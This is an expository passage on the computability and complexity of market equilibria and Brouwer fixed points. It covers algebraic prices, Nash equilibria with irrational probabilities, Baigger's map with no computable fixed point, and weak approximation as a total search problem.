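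The same encoding lets a machine approximate the root to any precision. Since x² − 2 is negative at 1 and positive at the midpoint 3/2, the root lies between 1 and 3/2. Each further halving of the interval adds a binary digit. According to *The complexity of approximating the complex-valued Ising model on bounded degree graphs* (2021), a machine can add, subtract, multiply, divide and compare real algebraic numbers in time polynomial in the length of their encodings. It can also confirm that two of them are equal, which is impossible from approximations alone.

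The objection is therefore right in principle for any economy whose equilibrium conditions are polynomial equations and inequalities. Alfred Tarski showed in 1948 how to decide whether any statement about real numbers built from such conditions is true, as Schaefer and Štefankovič recount in *Fixed Points, Nash Equilibria, and the Existential Theory of the Reals*. His method eliminates unknowns, so a machine can reduce the equilibrium conditions to a condition on the first price alone. The prices that satisfy it form finitely many points and intervals. The machine picks a rational number from an interval or, if there are only isolated points, a root of one of the polynomials. It then fixes that price and repeats the process for the next one, until it has an exact equilibrium written in finitely many symbols.

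### Short economies with long answers

The trouble begins when square roots add up. If x = √2 + √3, then x² = 5 + 2√6, and squaring x² − 5 = 2√6 gives x⁴ − 10x² + 1 = 0. The four roots are √2 + √3, √2 − √3, −√2 + √3 and −√2 − √3. Adding √5 to the sum doubles the degree again, and the polynomial becomes

x⁸ − 40x⁶ + 352x⁴ − 960x² + 576.

The sum of the square roots of n distinct primes has degree 2^n. If a polynomial with rational coefficients has √2 + √3 + √5 as a root, then −√2 + √3 + √5 is also a root, and so is the sum with any other choice of signs. For n primes, the 2^n choices of signs give 2^n different roots, so the degree is at least 2^n. A lemma in *A computational approach to the Kostant-Sekiguchi correspondence* (2012) proves this, and *Taming Infinity one Chunk at a Time* (2025) shows that the lowest-degree polynomial has no other roots.

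A small economy can have such a sum as a price. In economy C, good 0 costs 1, and there are n other goods, each with its own pair of traders. Pair i is a copy of economy A with the i-th prime, d_i, in place of 2, so one trader owns a unit of good i and the other owns d_i units of good 0. The pair's market clears only if good i costs √d_i.

Economy C also has a single ticket and two more traders. Ann owns one unit of each of goods 1 to n and wants only tickets. Ben owns the ticket and wants goods 1 to n in equal amounts. Ann spends her whole income on the ticket, so its price must equal the total price of her goods. With the proceeds, Ben can buy exactly one unit of each good, which is what Ann sells. Their trade leaves the pairs' markets unchanged, and the only equilibrium price of the ticket is √2 + √3 + √5 + ... + √d_n.

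With n = 30, economy C has 62 traders and 32 goods, and no number in its description exceeds 113, the thirtieth prime. The polynomial for the ticket price has degree 2^30, which is over a billion. Leaving out zero coefficients removes only the odd powers of x, because Descartes' rule of signs implies that all 2^29 + 1 coefficients of the even powers are nonzero. Adding two encoded numbers takes polynomial time in the length of their encodings, but here each addition also doubles the degree.

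A program could instead print the formula √2 + √3 + √5 + ..., which is exact and short, but this leaves the difficult calculation to whoever uses the answer. Even deciding whether the ticket costs more than a given whole number is an instance of the square-root-sum problem, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. If any exact description counted as an answer, a program could copy its input and add the words "the equilibrium of this economy", since the data of economy C already describe its equilibrium exactly. An answer is useful only if it makes the prices easier to compare and calculate with than the original data do.

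Formulas with roots also do not exist in every case. Orzech and Rinard (2025), in *Nash Equilibria with Irradical Probabilities*, construct a game with four players, two actions each and payoffs of 0, 1 and 2. In its only Nash equilibrium, the first player chooses one action with a probability of about 0.529, which is a root of

7z⁶ − 42z⁵ + 89z⁴ − 83z³ + 40z² − 10z + 1.

This probability cannot be written as a formula using only whole numbers, arithmetic and roots of any order. An isolating interval can still represent it exactly, since the polynomial has exactly one root between 1/2 and 3/5. In Orzech and Rinard's five-player game, the polynomials have degree 26 and ten-digit coefficients.

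Rational solutions can also be too long to write out. The map that sends a point (u_1, ..., u_m) of the unit cube to (1/2, u_1², ..., u_{m−1}²) has only one fixed point, with coordinates 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on, each the square of the one before. Schaefer and Štefankovič use this map inside a larger fixed-point problem. With 41 coordinates, the last has a denominator of more than a trillion bits. Keeping every coordinate between 0 and 1, as normalised prices are, therefore does not limit the number of bits needed to write it exactly.

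An approximation avoids this growth. A number between 0 and 1 has an approximation within 2^-k that takes about k bits to write, whatever its degree or denominator. If the degree and coefficients of its minimal polynomial are small, a good enough approximation determines the exact number. *Exact Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games* (2012) cites an algorithm by Ravi Kannan, Arjen Lenstra and László Lovász that finds this polynomial from such an approximation and bounds on the degree and coefficients. Its running time is polynomial in the degree bound and in the number of digits of the coefficient bound, but for economy C the degree is exponential in the number of goods.

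### Games that encode polynomials

Nash equilibria show how varied exact solutions can be. A player who mixes several actions at an equilibrium must expect the same payoff from each, or they would drop the worse ones. In a two-player game, this gives linear equations in the other player's probabilities. For example, if the other player chooses their first action with probability q, and a player's two actions have expected payoffs 3q and 1 − q, the player mixes them only if q = 1/4.

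In a two-player game with rational payoffs, once we know which actions each player uses with positive probability, the remaining equilibrium conditions are linear, as in markets with linear utilities. They therefore have a rational solution if they have any. Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, so every two-player game with rational payoffs has a rational one. The numerators and denominators of its probabilities have polynomially many bits because they come from solving a linear system. Etessami and Yannakakis note that the hard part is finding the right set of actions, after which computing the probabilities takes only polynomial time.

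With three players, the equations multiply one opponent's probability by another's. In a three-player game by Orzech and Rinard, let x_1, x_2 and x_3 be the probabilities with which the players choose the first of their two actions. At the only equilibrium all three players mix, so that

2x_2 − x_2x_3 = 1, x_1x_3 − x_1 − 2x_3 + 1 = 0 and 3x_1x_2 = 1.

Eliminating x_1 and x_2 leaves x_3² + 3x_3 − 1 = 0, so x_3 = (√13 − 3)/2, or about 0.303. Orzech and Rinard prove that every three-player game with two actions per player and integer payoffs has at least one equilibrium that can be written using no roots other than square roots.

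The degree has no limit as the number of actions per player grows. Bubelis proved in 1979 that every real algebraic number can appear in an equilibrium of some three-player game with integer payoffs. Etessami and Yannakakis explain that the number can be a player's payoff or, after rescaling to fit between 0 and 1, the probability of an action. The other probabilities may still be simple. For example, one player in Bubelis's game can choose all actions equally often.

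In *Universality Of Nash Equilibria*, Datta extends this from single numbers to solution sets, proving that every real algebraic variety is isomorphic to the set of fully mixed equilibria of some three-player game. A real algebraic variety is the set of real solutions of a system of polynomial equations, such as the circle x² + y² = 1. An equilibrium is fully mixed if every player uses every action with positive probability. Isomorphic here means that a continuous, reversible map defined by polynomial conditions connects the two sets, possibly after adding extra dimensions in which the points can vary freely.

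The construction uses Horner's rule, which evaluates a polynomial by alternately multiplying by x and adding a coefficient. For example, 2x³ + x² − 1 equals ((2x + 1)x + 0)x − 1. One player's probability represents x, and other players' probabilities represent the intermediate results, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The payoffs make a player indifferent between two actions only if a given step is correct.

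For the equation 2x² = 1, this can give a game with three players, whom Datta calls Alice, Bob and Critter. Each has two actions, and they choose their first actions with probabilities a, b and c respectively. The second action always has a payoff of 0. The first has an expected payoff of c − b for Alice, 2ac − 1 for Bob and b − a for Critter. In an equilibrium where all three mix, these expected payoffs must all be zero, so a = b = c and 2a² = 1, which gives a = 1/√2.

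The game has another equilibrium, in which everyone always chooses the first action. Bob then gets 1 instead of 0, and Alice and Critter get 0 whatever they do. A program that looks for any equilibrium may return this one, which does not help solve the equation. Datta's theorem therefore does not give a reduction, a way to solve the equations by solving the game. Etessami and Yannakakis add that some equations, such as x² + 1 = 0, have no real solution, while every game has an equilibrium.

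The games also grow too fast for the reduction to be efficient. For m equations in n unknowns, with no unknown raised to a power above d, Datta's general construction gives one player m((1+d)^n − 1) + 1 actions. Twenty quadratic equations in 20 unknowns have at most 4,620 coefficients, but that player gets about 70 billion actions. Another version of Datta's construction gives each player only two actions but needs nd + m players. For the same equations that is 60 players, and a full payoff table lists 2^60 combinations of actions.

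*Semi-algebraic sets and equilibria of binary games* (2016) removes the unwanted equilibria. It constructs games with two actions per player and integer payoffs in which the first n players' probabilities, taken over all equilibria, form exactly a given nonempty set of solutions to polynomial equations and inequalities in the unit cube. The number of players is moderate, but the paper's bound on the payoffs allows exponentially many digits.

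An isomorphism between solution sets does not by itself preserve the exact numbers in them. Orzech and Rinard point out that a single irrational point is isomorphic to a single rational one, so a game's equilibria could be isomorphic to a set of irrational solutions while all their probabilities are rational. Datta avoids this problem for one equation in one unknown, where one player's probabilities in the fully mixed equilibria are exactly the equation's roots between 0 and 1.

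### Machines that calculate with real numbers

Another way to avoid approximation is to change the machine. In 1989, Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Stephen Smale proposed a model in which each memory cell holds an exact real number. In one step, the machine can add, subtract, multiply or divide two such numbers, or compare them to choose the next instruction. Braverman and Cook (2008), in *Computing over the Reals*, contrast this with the "bit model", in which a machine reads rational approximations to the input and prints rational approximations to the output.

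A Blum-Shub-Smale machine still cannot print √2 if it starts with only rational numbers. As with Elken's finite algorithms, its arithmetic gives only rational results, and its comparisons only choose the next instruction. *Noncomputable functions in the Blum-Shub-Smale model* (Calvert, Kramer and Miller, 2011) states the general rule that every number in a run comes from the inputs and the program's built-in constants by ordinary arithmetic. Such a machine therefore cannot output the equilibrium prices of economy A from its whole-number data.

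However, given √2 in a cell, the machine can square it and compare the result with 2, so it can verify an exact equilibrium of economy A but not produce one. It can also approximate √2 by Newton's method, which replaces x with (x + 2/x)/2. Starting from 1, the method gives 3/2, 17/12 and 577/408, which are rational numbers that a Turing machine can compute too.

Building √2 into the program would let it solve economy A, but not the same economy with three units of good 2, where the price ratio is √3. No finite list of constants is enough, because arithmetic on finitely many numbers cannot produce all real algebraic numbers, as Calvert and colleagues note. Adding root operations would cover both economies but not the four-player game, whose equilibrium probabilities cannot be written using arithmetic and roots.

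The model also counts each operation as one step, however long the numbers are. Starting from 2 and squaring repeatedly gives 4, 16, 256 and, after k steps, 2^(2^k). Forty squarings take 40 steps in this model, but a Turing machine would have to write more than a trillion bits. Miltzow (2026), in *Beyond Bits*, warns that an algorithm can look fast in such a model even though it has to process a large number of bits.

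A theorem by Adi Shamir shows how much work can count as one step. A real-number machine that can also round down to a whole number can factor whole numbers in polynomial time. Miltzow notes that nobody knows whether an ordinary machine can do the same. The method packs many numbers into one. In binary, the six-bit blocks of (2^6 + 1)^6 are 1, 6, 15, 20, 15, 6 and 1, the coefficients in the expansion of (x + y)^6. Rounding lets the machine extract the middle block, 20, and 20 × (3!)² = 6!. Repeating this step quickly produces enormous factorials. A number N shares a factor with k! exactly when N has a factor between 2 and k, so a binary search on k finds the smallest such factor.

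Blum, Shub and Smale's machine has no rounding operation, and Miltzow knows of no such shortcut without access to a number's digits. Long numbers may still give the machine an advantage on yes-or-no questions. Miltzow proves that a Turing machine could match the Blum–Shub–Smale machine's polynomial-time answers if it could determine in one step whether a short sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications, starting from 1, ends in a positive number. Carrying out the sequence is impractical because its numbers can have exponentially many bits.

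## Computable functions and economies with no computable solution

Every irrational price in the economies so far is still a computable number. A short program approximates √2 to any accuracy, and another does the same for the ticket price in economy C, although the polynomial for that price has a degree of over a billion. Some Brouwer maps lack even this kind of answer. A machine can evaluate them to any accuracy, yet none of their fixed points is computable. (A point of the square is computable if both of its coordinates are computable numbers.)

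A map with no computable fixed point is easy to construct if the map itself need not be computable. Let a be a non-computable point of the square, and let F move every point halfway towards a, so that a is the only fixed point. Potgieter (2008), in *Computable counter-examples to the Brouwer fixed-point theorem*, points out that F is not computable either. A program that evaluated F at the corner (0, 0) would produce a/2, and doubling the result would give a. It is harder to find a computable function with no computable fixed point.

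### Two definitions of a computable function

Andrei Markov's school in Russia called a function F computable if a single algorithm turns any program that approximates a point x into a program that approximates F(x). Such a function needs to be defined only at computable points.

A definition from the Polish school also requires a computable modulus of continuity, a program that, given n, prints an m such that any two points within 2^-m of each other have values within 2^-n of each other. For x² on the interval [0,1], m = n + 1 is enough, because x² − y² = (x − y)(x + y) and x + y is at most 2. With a modulus, the values at rational points determine the whole function. To find F(x) to within 2^-n, one can evaluate F at a rational point within 2^-m of x, whether or not x is computable. The function therefore extends continuously to the whole square, and Brouwer's theorem applies to it. A function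 that is computable only in Markov's sense may have no continuous extension, so Brouwer's theorem may not apply to it.

### Intervals that cover only the computable numbers

The known examples for both definitions start from a program that prints a list of intervals with rational endpoints. The intervals overlap only at their endpoints, and together they contain every computable number between 0 and 1 but miss some of the noncomputable ones.

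The list comes from a tree that the logician Stephen Kleene described in 1952. A binary tree is a set of finite strings of zeros and ones that contains every initial part of each of its strings. An infinite path is an infinite sequence whose initial parts all belong to the tree. By weak König's lemma, every infinite binary tree has an infinite path. Kleene's tree is infinite and a machine can decide which strings belong to it, but none of its infinite paths is computable.

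Such a tree can be built by numbering all programs from 0 and the digits of each string from 0. A string of length L belongs to the tree unless, for some n below L, program n halts on input n within L steps and outputs digit n of the string.

This tree has an infinite path whose nth digit differs from the output of program n on input n, or is 0 if that program never halts. No initial part of this path meets the condition for exclusion. But the path cannot be computable. If it were, some program n would print the path's kth digit on input k, for every k. On input n, it would print the nth digit after some number of steps, and every sufficiently long initial part of the path would then meet the condition for exclusion.

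Each string also stands for the interval of numbers whose binary digits begin with that string, so 101 stands for the interval from 5/8 to 6/8. The list contains the interval of every string that is outside the tree but whose shorter initial parts are all inside it. For example, if program 0 outputs 1 on input 0 after three steps, then no three-digit string beginning with 1 is in the tree, so the list covers everything from 1/2 to 1.

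The binary digits of a computable number form a computable sequence, which is not a path of the tree. The sequence therefore leaves the tree at some point, and the number lies in the corresponding interval. Numbers whose digits follow an infinite path lie in no interval. An endpoint such as 1/2 has two binary expansions, 0.1000... and 0.0111.... Both leave the tree, so intervals from the list meet the endpoint from both sides.

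No finite part of this list covers all the computable numbers. On the full interval [0,1], the Heine-Borel theorem guarantees that if infinitely many open intervals cover the whole interval, finitely many of them do too. Richter and Wong (1996), in *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*, note that this theorem fails if only computable numbers are available.

### Orevkov's map

In 1963 the Russian logician V. P. Orevkov used such a list to construct a map that moves every computable point of the square. Pairing the intervals gives rectangles that together contain all computable points. Orevkov's map first sends every computable point to the edge of the square, leaving points already on the edge where they are, and then rotates the edge by 90 degrees. All values of the map lie on the edge, so any fixed point would have to lie there too, but the rotation moves every point of the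 edge.

No continuous function can do the first step for the whole square, but one can if the square has a hole, by stretching the hole outwards until everything lies on the edge. The rectangles always leave holes, however many of them the program has listed.

One can therefore define the first step one rectangle at a time, in an order that leaves part of each new rectangle's border next to area not yet covered. For example, if the new rectangle touches earlier ones along one side, the map squashes it onto that side and then applies the rule already defined there. If earlier rectangles surrounded the new one completely, the values along its border might wind once around the edge of the square, and no continuous map of the rectangle could match them.

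To evaluate the map at a computable point, a machine lists rectangles until they surround the point and then applies the rule, so the map is computable in Markov's sense. Tanaka (2011) observes in *Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem with Sequentially at Most One Fixed Point* that the map has no continuous extension to the whole square. It sends some arbitrarily close pairs of computable points to points that are far apart. Orevkov's map therefore doesn't contradict Brouwer's theorem, which covers only functions that are continuous on the whole square.

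### Baigger's map

Baigger (1985), in *Die Nichtkonstruktivität des Brouwerschen Fixpunktsatzes*, closed this gap with a map that has a computable modulus of continuity. The map has fixed points, as Brouwer's theorem requires, but none is computable. In Potgieter's account, the map moves points towards a moving target.

Let C_n be the part of the square that the first n intervals cover when paired with each other. Let v_n be the left end of the first gap between these intervals, going right from 0. As n grows, v_n never decreases, and it converges to the smallest number v that no interval contains, which is not computable. The target at stage n is the point (v_n, v_n).

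At stage n, the map moves the points of C_n that are more than 2^-n away from uncovered territory and leaves all others in place. Just inside the border of the moving region, each point moves towards the current target by an amount proportional to its distance from that border. The next stage extends the moving region and turns the movement near the new border towards the new target, but it does not change the map at points more than 1.5 · 2^-n away from the territory that was uncovered at stage n. One can choose the new movements small enough that the stages converge at a known rate, so a program can compute the limiting map f on the whole square.

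Every computable point eventually lies deep enough inside C_n that later stages do not change how f moves it. The fixed points of f are the points with at least one coordinate outside all the intervals, and they form horizontal and vertical lines across the square. For example, (v, 1/2) is a fixed point, but it is not computable because v is not.

The construction needs two dimensions because the direction in which points move has to change. If each point's movement is drawn as an arrow, an arrow in a plane can turn gradually from one target towards the next without getting shorter. On a line, an arrow can change from right to left only by shrinking to zero length, and the place where this happens is a new fixed point, which may be computable.

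### Computable fixed points in one dimension

A computable Brouwer map f of [0,1] always has a computable fixed point. If f has a rational fixed point, that point is computable. Otherwise f(x) − x is nonzero at every rational x, so a machine can determine its sign by computing it accurately enough. The machine can then approximate a fixed point to any accuracy by repeatedly halving the interval and keeping the half where the sign changes.

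This argument proves that a suitable program exists for each f, but gives no method for choosing it. In *Computability and Analysis, a Historical Approach*, Brattka (2016) traces the existence result to Alan Turing and Ernst Specker and contrasts it with a theorem that no single algorithm can find a solution from a program for the function.

The difficulty can arise when f(x) − x stays close to zero over an interval. Suppose f(x) − x falls linearly from 1/4 at x = 0 to some small number c at x = 1/3, stays at c until x = 2/3, and then falls linearly to −1/4 at x = 1. The only fixed point is above 2/3 if c is positive and below 1/3 if c is negative. If c is zero, every point from 1/3 to 2/3 is fixed.

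Suppose an algorithm has to print a number within 1/10 of a fixed point, and c is zero. It must stop after reading c to finite accuracy, so it would print the same number for some tiny positive c and some tiny negative c. If that number is at most 1/2, it is wrong for the positive c, and if it is more than 1/2, it is wrong for the negative one. For each particular c, a correct program still exists, since we could build the right answer into it.

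### Weak König's lemma and connected choice

Conversely, we can build an infinite tree from any computable map f of the square to itself. We divide the square into four smaller squares, each of these into four more, and so on, and we drop a small square once a computation shows that f moves every point in it. The remaining squares form an infinite tree because f has a fixed point and no computation can rule out the squares containing it. The squares along any infinite path through the tree shrink to a fixed point.

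Weak König's lemma therefore yields fixed points, and Baigger's construction turns Kleene's tree into a map with no computable fixed point. Reverse mathematics compares theorems by the axioms their proofs need. Potgieter describes how researchers in this field showed that the lemma and Brouwer's theorem are equivalent over RCA₀, a weak system of axioms.

The trees also limit how far from computable the fixed points have to be. The halting problem asks whether a given program ever stops, and no algorithm solves it. Brattka credits Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare with proving in 1972 that every computable infinite binary tree has a "low" path, meaning that the halting problem for programs that can look up digits of the path is no harder than the ordinary halting problem. Every computable Brouwer map therefore has a fixed point that is almost computable in this sense.

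Equivalence in reverse mathematics does not determine how hard it is to find a fixed point when f is the input. Each fixed point of Baigger's map has at least one coordinate outside all the intervals, and that coordinate would give a path through the tree, but no general method can identify which of the two coordinates it is. Brattka, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Connected Choice and the Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem*, therefore compare the tasks themselves. They count two tasks as equivalent if a machine can solve either one with a single call to a solver for the other.

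They prove that finding a fixed point is equivalent to connected choice in the same dimension. Connected choice takes an endless list of open balls that together fill the outside of some nonempty, closed and connected set in the cube, and must output a point of the set. On a line, the set is an interval or a single point, and the list gives bounds on its two ends that move inwards. From dimension two upwards, the sets can encode any infinite binary tree, so finding a fixed point is exactly as hard as finding an infinite path through such a tree.

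In three dimensions, an extra coordinate solves the problem of telling the coordinates apart. Given any nonempty closed set A of numbers between 0 and 1, Brattka and colleagues build a connected set from three parts:

- points (x, y, 0) with x in A,
- points (x, y, z) with both x and y in A,
- points (x, y, 1) with y in A.

If z is below 1, x must be in A, and if z is above 0, y must be in A. A machine with good enough approximations to z can always confirm at least one of these inequalities. The proof for two dimensions uses a more complicated limiting construction.

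Limiting the map's steepness helps only in a special case. If F multiplies every distance between points by at most some fixed factor below 1, applying it repeatedly converges to its only fixed point, with a known bound on the error at each step. Brattka and colleagues show that if F may increase distances by any fixed factor above 1, finding a fixed point is as hard as it is with no limit on steepness.

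### An economy with no computable equilibrium

The formula z(p) = f(p) − λ(p) · p from the introduction turns a Brouwer map f on the price simplex into an excess demand function whose zeros are the fixed points of f. The factor λ(p) is Σ_i p_i f_i(p) divided by Σ_i p_i².

Suppose there are three goods, p = (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and f(p) = (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). The two sums are 5/16 and 3/8, so λ(p) is 5/6 and the excess demands are −1/6, 7/24 and 1/24. Their total value at prices p is −8/96 + 7/96 + 1/96 = 0, as Walras's law requires.

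The formula uses only arithmetic, and with n goods the denominator of λ(p) is never below 1/n, so z is computable if f is. The prices of three goods form a triangle. A computable map with a computable inverse stretches a square into a triangle, so Baigger's map gives a computable excess demand function with no computable equilibrium. With only two goods, the prices form a line segment, and a computable excess demand function that is continuous up to the ends always has a computable equilibrium.

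Turning an excess demand function into an economy requires traders whose preferences and endowments generate it. *Non-computability of competitive equilibrium* (Wong and Richter, 1999) constructs them by proving a computable version of the theorem that such traders exist. Every component of the resulting exchange economy is computable, but none of its equilibria are.

The traders' own decisions do not cause the lack of a computable solution. Richter and Wong (1996) call a preference computable if an algorithm can confirm that one bundle is better than another whenever it is. They show that such a preference has a computable utility function. A computable utility function may have no computable best bundle within a budget, but they prove that such a bundle exists if the function is quasiconcave, meaning roughly that the trader likes mixtures. If prices and income always determine a single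 best bundle, one algorithm can compute that bundle from the prices and income.

Mixtures help because the best bundles then form a convex set. Consider a utility function with a computable modulus of continuity. The amounts of good 1 in the best bundles form an interval or a single number. An interval contains a rational number, and a machine can approximate a single number by ruling out all others. Fixing this amount leaves a convex set with one good fewer, and the same step works again. This method fails for Baigger's fixed points because setting the first coordinate to 1/2 leaves only points whose second coordinate lies outside all the intervals, and none of these points is computable. Each trader can therefore compute what to buy at given computable prices, but no program can compute prices at which the markets clear.

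Richter and Wong's *Computability, Definability, and Bounded Rationality* also considers agents who can use any number they can define, even if they cannot compute it. For example, the number v cannot be computed, but "the smallest number that no interval on the list contains" defines it exactly. Equilibria still exist when agents can use such numbers.

### Velupillai's criticism and its limits

Governments and researchers use "computable general equilibrium" models to estimate the effects of taxes and trade policies. *The Foundations of Computable General Equilibrium Theory* (Velupillai, 2005) argues that the standard model is neither computable nor constructive in the mathematical sense. *Uncomputability and undecidability in economic theory* (Velupillai, 2009) extends the criticism to economic theory as a whole. In this view, economists first describe markets with theorems with no computational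 content and then look for "impossible and intractable approximations" to equilibria that no machine can compute.

Velupillai is right that no algorithm can find an exact equilibrium for every economy with continuous excess demand. The proof in the 2009 paper is less convincing, because it claims that an algorithm for finding equilibria would decide the halting problem but does not show how to encode a program's halting in an economy. It also attributes the difficulty to the factor λ(p), which it says no algorithm can define. But for a computable f, a machine can calculate λ(p) by ordinary arithmetic, and the difficulty is in finding the prices at which excess demand is zero.

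Velupillai would prefer to write supply and demand as polynomial equations with whole-number or rational unknowns. This would keep prices in a form a machine can print, but economy A would then have no equilibrium, since r² = 2 has no rational solution. The change would also not remove undecidability because, as Velupillai acknowledges, no algorithm can decide in general whether polynomial equations have solutions in whole numbers.

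Economies written for practical use usually have a computable equilibrium. If finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities with rational coefficients describe the equilibrium conditions, Tarski's method from the previous section finds an equilibrium whose prices are algebraic numbers, which are all computable. A finite program describes Wong and Richter's economy, but that program has to keep running other programs and react when one of them halts, which no finite set of polynomial conditions can express.

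An equilibrium is also computable if no others lie close to it, provided that excess demand is computable and has a computable modulus of continuity on the whole simplex. A program can start with a small region that contains only this equilibrium and keep ruling out parts where the price map moves every point, until what remains shrinks to the equilibrium. So if such an economy has finitely many equilibria, all of them are computable. Tanaka gives a related condition under which even a constructive proof, which must show how to find what it proves exists, yields an exact fixed point. If F moves the points of two sequences by distances that shrink to zero, the distance between the sequences must also shrink to zero.

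### Games with real-number payoffs

Finite formulas help only if a machine has their coefficients exactly. *The Weihrauch degree of finding Nash equilibria in multiplayer games* (Crook and Pauly, 2021) studies games whose payoffs are real numbers that an algorithm can read only as approximations. Algorithms can find a Nash equilibrium when the payoffs are whole numbers, but no algorithm works for all games with real payoffs, even if there is only one player with two actions. The player has to choose the better action, and if the payoffs are equal, no finite accuracy can confirm that either action is at least as good as the other.

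The difficulty resembles dividing by a number that might be zero. Suppose an algorithm must solve bx = a for x between 0 and 1, given that 0 ≤ a ≤ b. If b is zero, any x in that range will do. Otherwise, x must be a/b. As long as the algorithm cannot tell b from zero, it cannot safely choose x. Pauly showed in 2010 that finding equilibria of two-player games is equivalent to solving finitely many such equations at once. For more players, Crook and Pauly prove that two rounds of these equations are enough, where the second round may depend on the answers to the first. They do not know whether one round is enough.

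This is a milder failure than Baigger's. Crook and Pauly show that a program can find an equilibrium if it is allowed to erase its output and start again finitely many times, and the number of players and actions limits how many restarts it needs. After the last restart, it computes like any other program. A game with computable payoffs therefore has a computable equilibrium, although no one may know which restart is the last. If the game has only one equilibrium, an algorithm can compute it from the payoffs without any restarts.

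Random guesses also help. One kind of randomised program eventually detects every wrong guess, but no program can compute a positive lower bound on its chance of success. Another kind has a known lower bound on its chance of success, but it may stop producing output, and nobody can tell when it has failed in this way.

### What a search can still find

Baigger's map has no computable fixed point, so no number of restarts would lead to one. A machine can still find points that the map hardly moves. Let F be any computable Brouwer map with a computable modulus of continuity, and let ε be a positive rational number. The machine goes through the rational points q one by one, computes the distance between F(q) and q to within ε/4, and stops when the computed distance is below ε/2. The true distance is then below 3ε/4, so q is a weak ε-approximate fixed point, meaning that F moves it by less than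 ε.

The search always ends because Brouwer's theorem guarantees an exact fixed point, and the continuous function F moves rational points close enough to it by less than ε/4. The computed distance between each of these points and its image is below ε/2, so the machine stops at one of them if it has not stopped earlier. The modulus of continuity determines in advance how fine a grid of rational points the machine needs to check. On the unit square, a grid with spacing 2^-10 has about a million points.

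Brouwer noticed that his theorem has a constructive version for approximate fixed points, as Brattka and colleagues mention. The argument above uses the exact fixed point only to prove that the search ends, and the machine never has to find it.

Repeating the search with ε = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on gives a sequence of points that F moves less and less, but the sequence may keep jumping between distant parts of the square. Some subsequence converges to a fixed point, but its existence does not give a program a way to choose which points to keep.

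A more careful program can avoid the jumps by tracking the small squares that could still contain a fixed point and always following the first surviving branch of the tree, in a fixed order. Each choice changes only finitely often, so the points converge to a fixed point. In *What Can Economists Compute?*, Richter and Wong (1999) give a general algorithm that approximates fixed points and equilibrium prices without selecting subsequences, but prove that no general method can also control the error.

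In Baigger's construction, for example, a program can print the rational targets (v_1, v_1), (v_2, v_2) and so on, which converge to the fixed point (v, v). If it could also compute how far along the sequence to go for an accuracy of 2^-n, v would be computable. But the next interval on the list may move the target a long way, and no program can always determine when the last large move has happened.

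## Defining an approximate fixed point so that every input has a checkable answer

A machine that tries rational points one by one always reaches a point that a given computable Brouwer map hardly moves, even if the map has no computable fixed point. We can therefore make finding such a point the task. The input is a description of a Brouwer map F and a positive rational number ε, and the output must be a rational point x with |F(x) − x| < ε, where |F(x) − x| is the largest change in any coordinate. Etessami and Yannakakis call this task weak approximation, to distinguish it from finding a point within ε of an exact fixed point.

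The task accepts every point that F moves by less than ε. Etessami and Yannakakis show why this matters with the problem of colouring a network so that linked nodes have different colours. The problem is trivial with unlimited colours, since each node can have its own, but deciding whether three colours are enough is NP-hard. Requiring the approximate fixed point to have some extra property could make weak approximation harder in the same way.

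### What a search problem needs

A search problem consists of a set of inputs and, for each input, a set of acceptable answers. Three conditions make it well posed for a Turing machine:

- Existence: every input has at least one acceptable answer.
- Short answers: the length of an acceptable answer is at most some fixed polynomial in the length of the input.
- Quick checking: a polynomial-time program can tell whether a proposed answer is acceptable.

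The class of problems that meet all three conditions is called TFNP, short for "total functional NP", where "total" means that every input has an answer. Factoring whole numbers is an example. Every whole number above 1 has a prime factorisation, the factors together have about as many bits as the number, and a program can quickly multiply them and test whether each is prime. The conditions do not limit how long it takes to find the factors.

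Brouwer's theorem guarantees an exact fixed point, so the problem of finding one meets the existence condition. If a program can evaluate F exactly at rational points, it can also check a rational candidate x quickly by comparing F(x) with x. But the problem fails the condition on short answers. Economies A and B have no rational equilibrium prices, so no list of fractions is acceptable. The map whose fixed point has coordinates 1/2, 1/4, 1/16 and so on has a rational answer, but it is far too long.

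Other problems fail only the checking condition. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues, 2020) explains that a smooth function on a closed, bounded region always has a local minimum, but testing whether a given point is one can be intractable even for simple functions. The paper therefore looks for points that approximately satisfy a weaker condition, roughly that the function doesn't slope downhill from the point in any direction that stays within the region. A program can test this condition quickly.

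Some researchers instead drop the requirement that answers be quick to check. *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) studies a refinement of Nash equilibrium in which players are less likely to make a mistake the more it would lower their payoff. Checking whether given strategies form such an equilibrium is NP-hard even in two-player games, so the paper uses a definition of total search problems without that requirement.

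A problem that meets all three conditions is unlikely to be NP-hard. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* explains the argument, due to Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou. Suppose one could quickly turn any logical formula into a Brouwer map, and quickly turn any approximate fixed point of that map into either values that make the formula true or a correct report that none exist. Then every formula that is never true would have a short, quickly checkable proof of that fact, namely an approximate fixed point of its map. NP would therefore equal co-NP, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely. Weak approximation can still be hard, but evidence for its hardness has to come from comparing it with other problems that always have an answer.

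### Rounding a fixed point to a grid

Weak approximation has short answers because rounding an exact fixed point gives an approximate one. Suppose that F maps the unit cube to itself and has Lipschitz constant L, which means that |F(x) − F(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all points x and y. Let x* be an exact fixed point and y a point within h of it. Since F(x*) = x*,

|F(y) − y| ≤ |F(y) − F(x*)| + |x* − y| ≤ Lh + h = (L + 1)h.

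So F moves y by less than ε if h is below ε/(L + 1).

Rounding each coordinate of x* down to a multiple of 2^-k gives a point within 2^-k of x*. F moves this point by at most (L + 1)2^-k, so each coordinate needs about log2((L + 1)/ε) binary digits. With L = 10 and ε = 1/1000, 2^-k must be below 1/11,000. Since 2^14 is 16,384, 14 digits are enough, and F moves the rounded point by at most 11/16,384, or about 0.0007. In 20 dimensions, the answer takes about 280 bits. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) uses the same rounding argument to show that approximate fixed points with short descriptions exist.

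On the price simplex, the rounded prices must still add up to 1. Suppose we round every price down to a multiple of 1/N. The sum then falls short of 1 by m/N for some whole number m, so we add 1/N to m of the prices that rounding changed. Each final price is less than 1/N away from its exact value.

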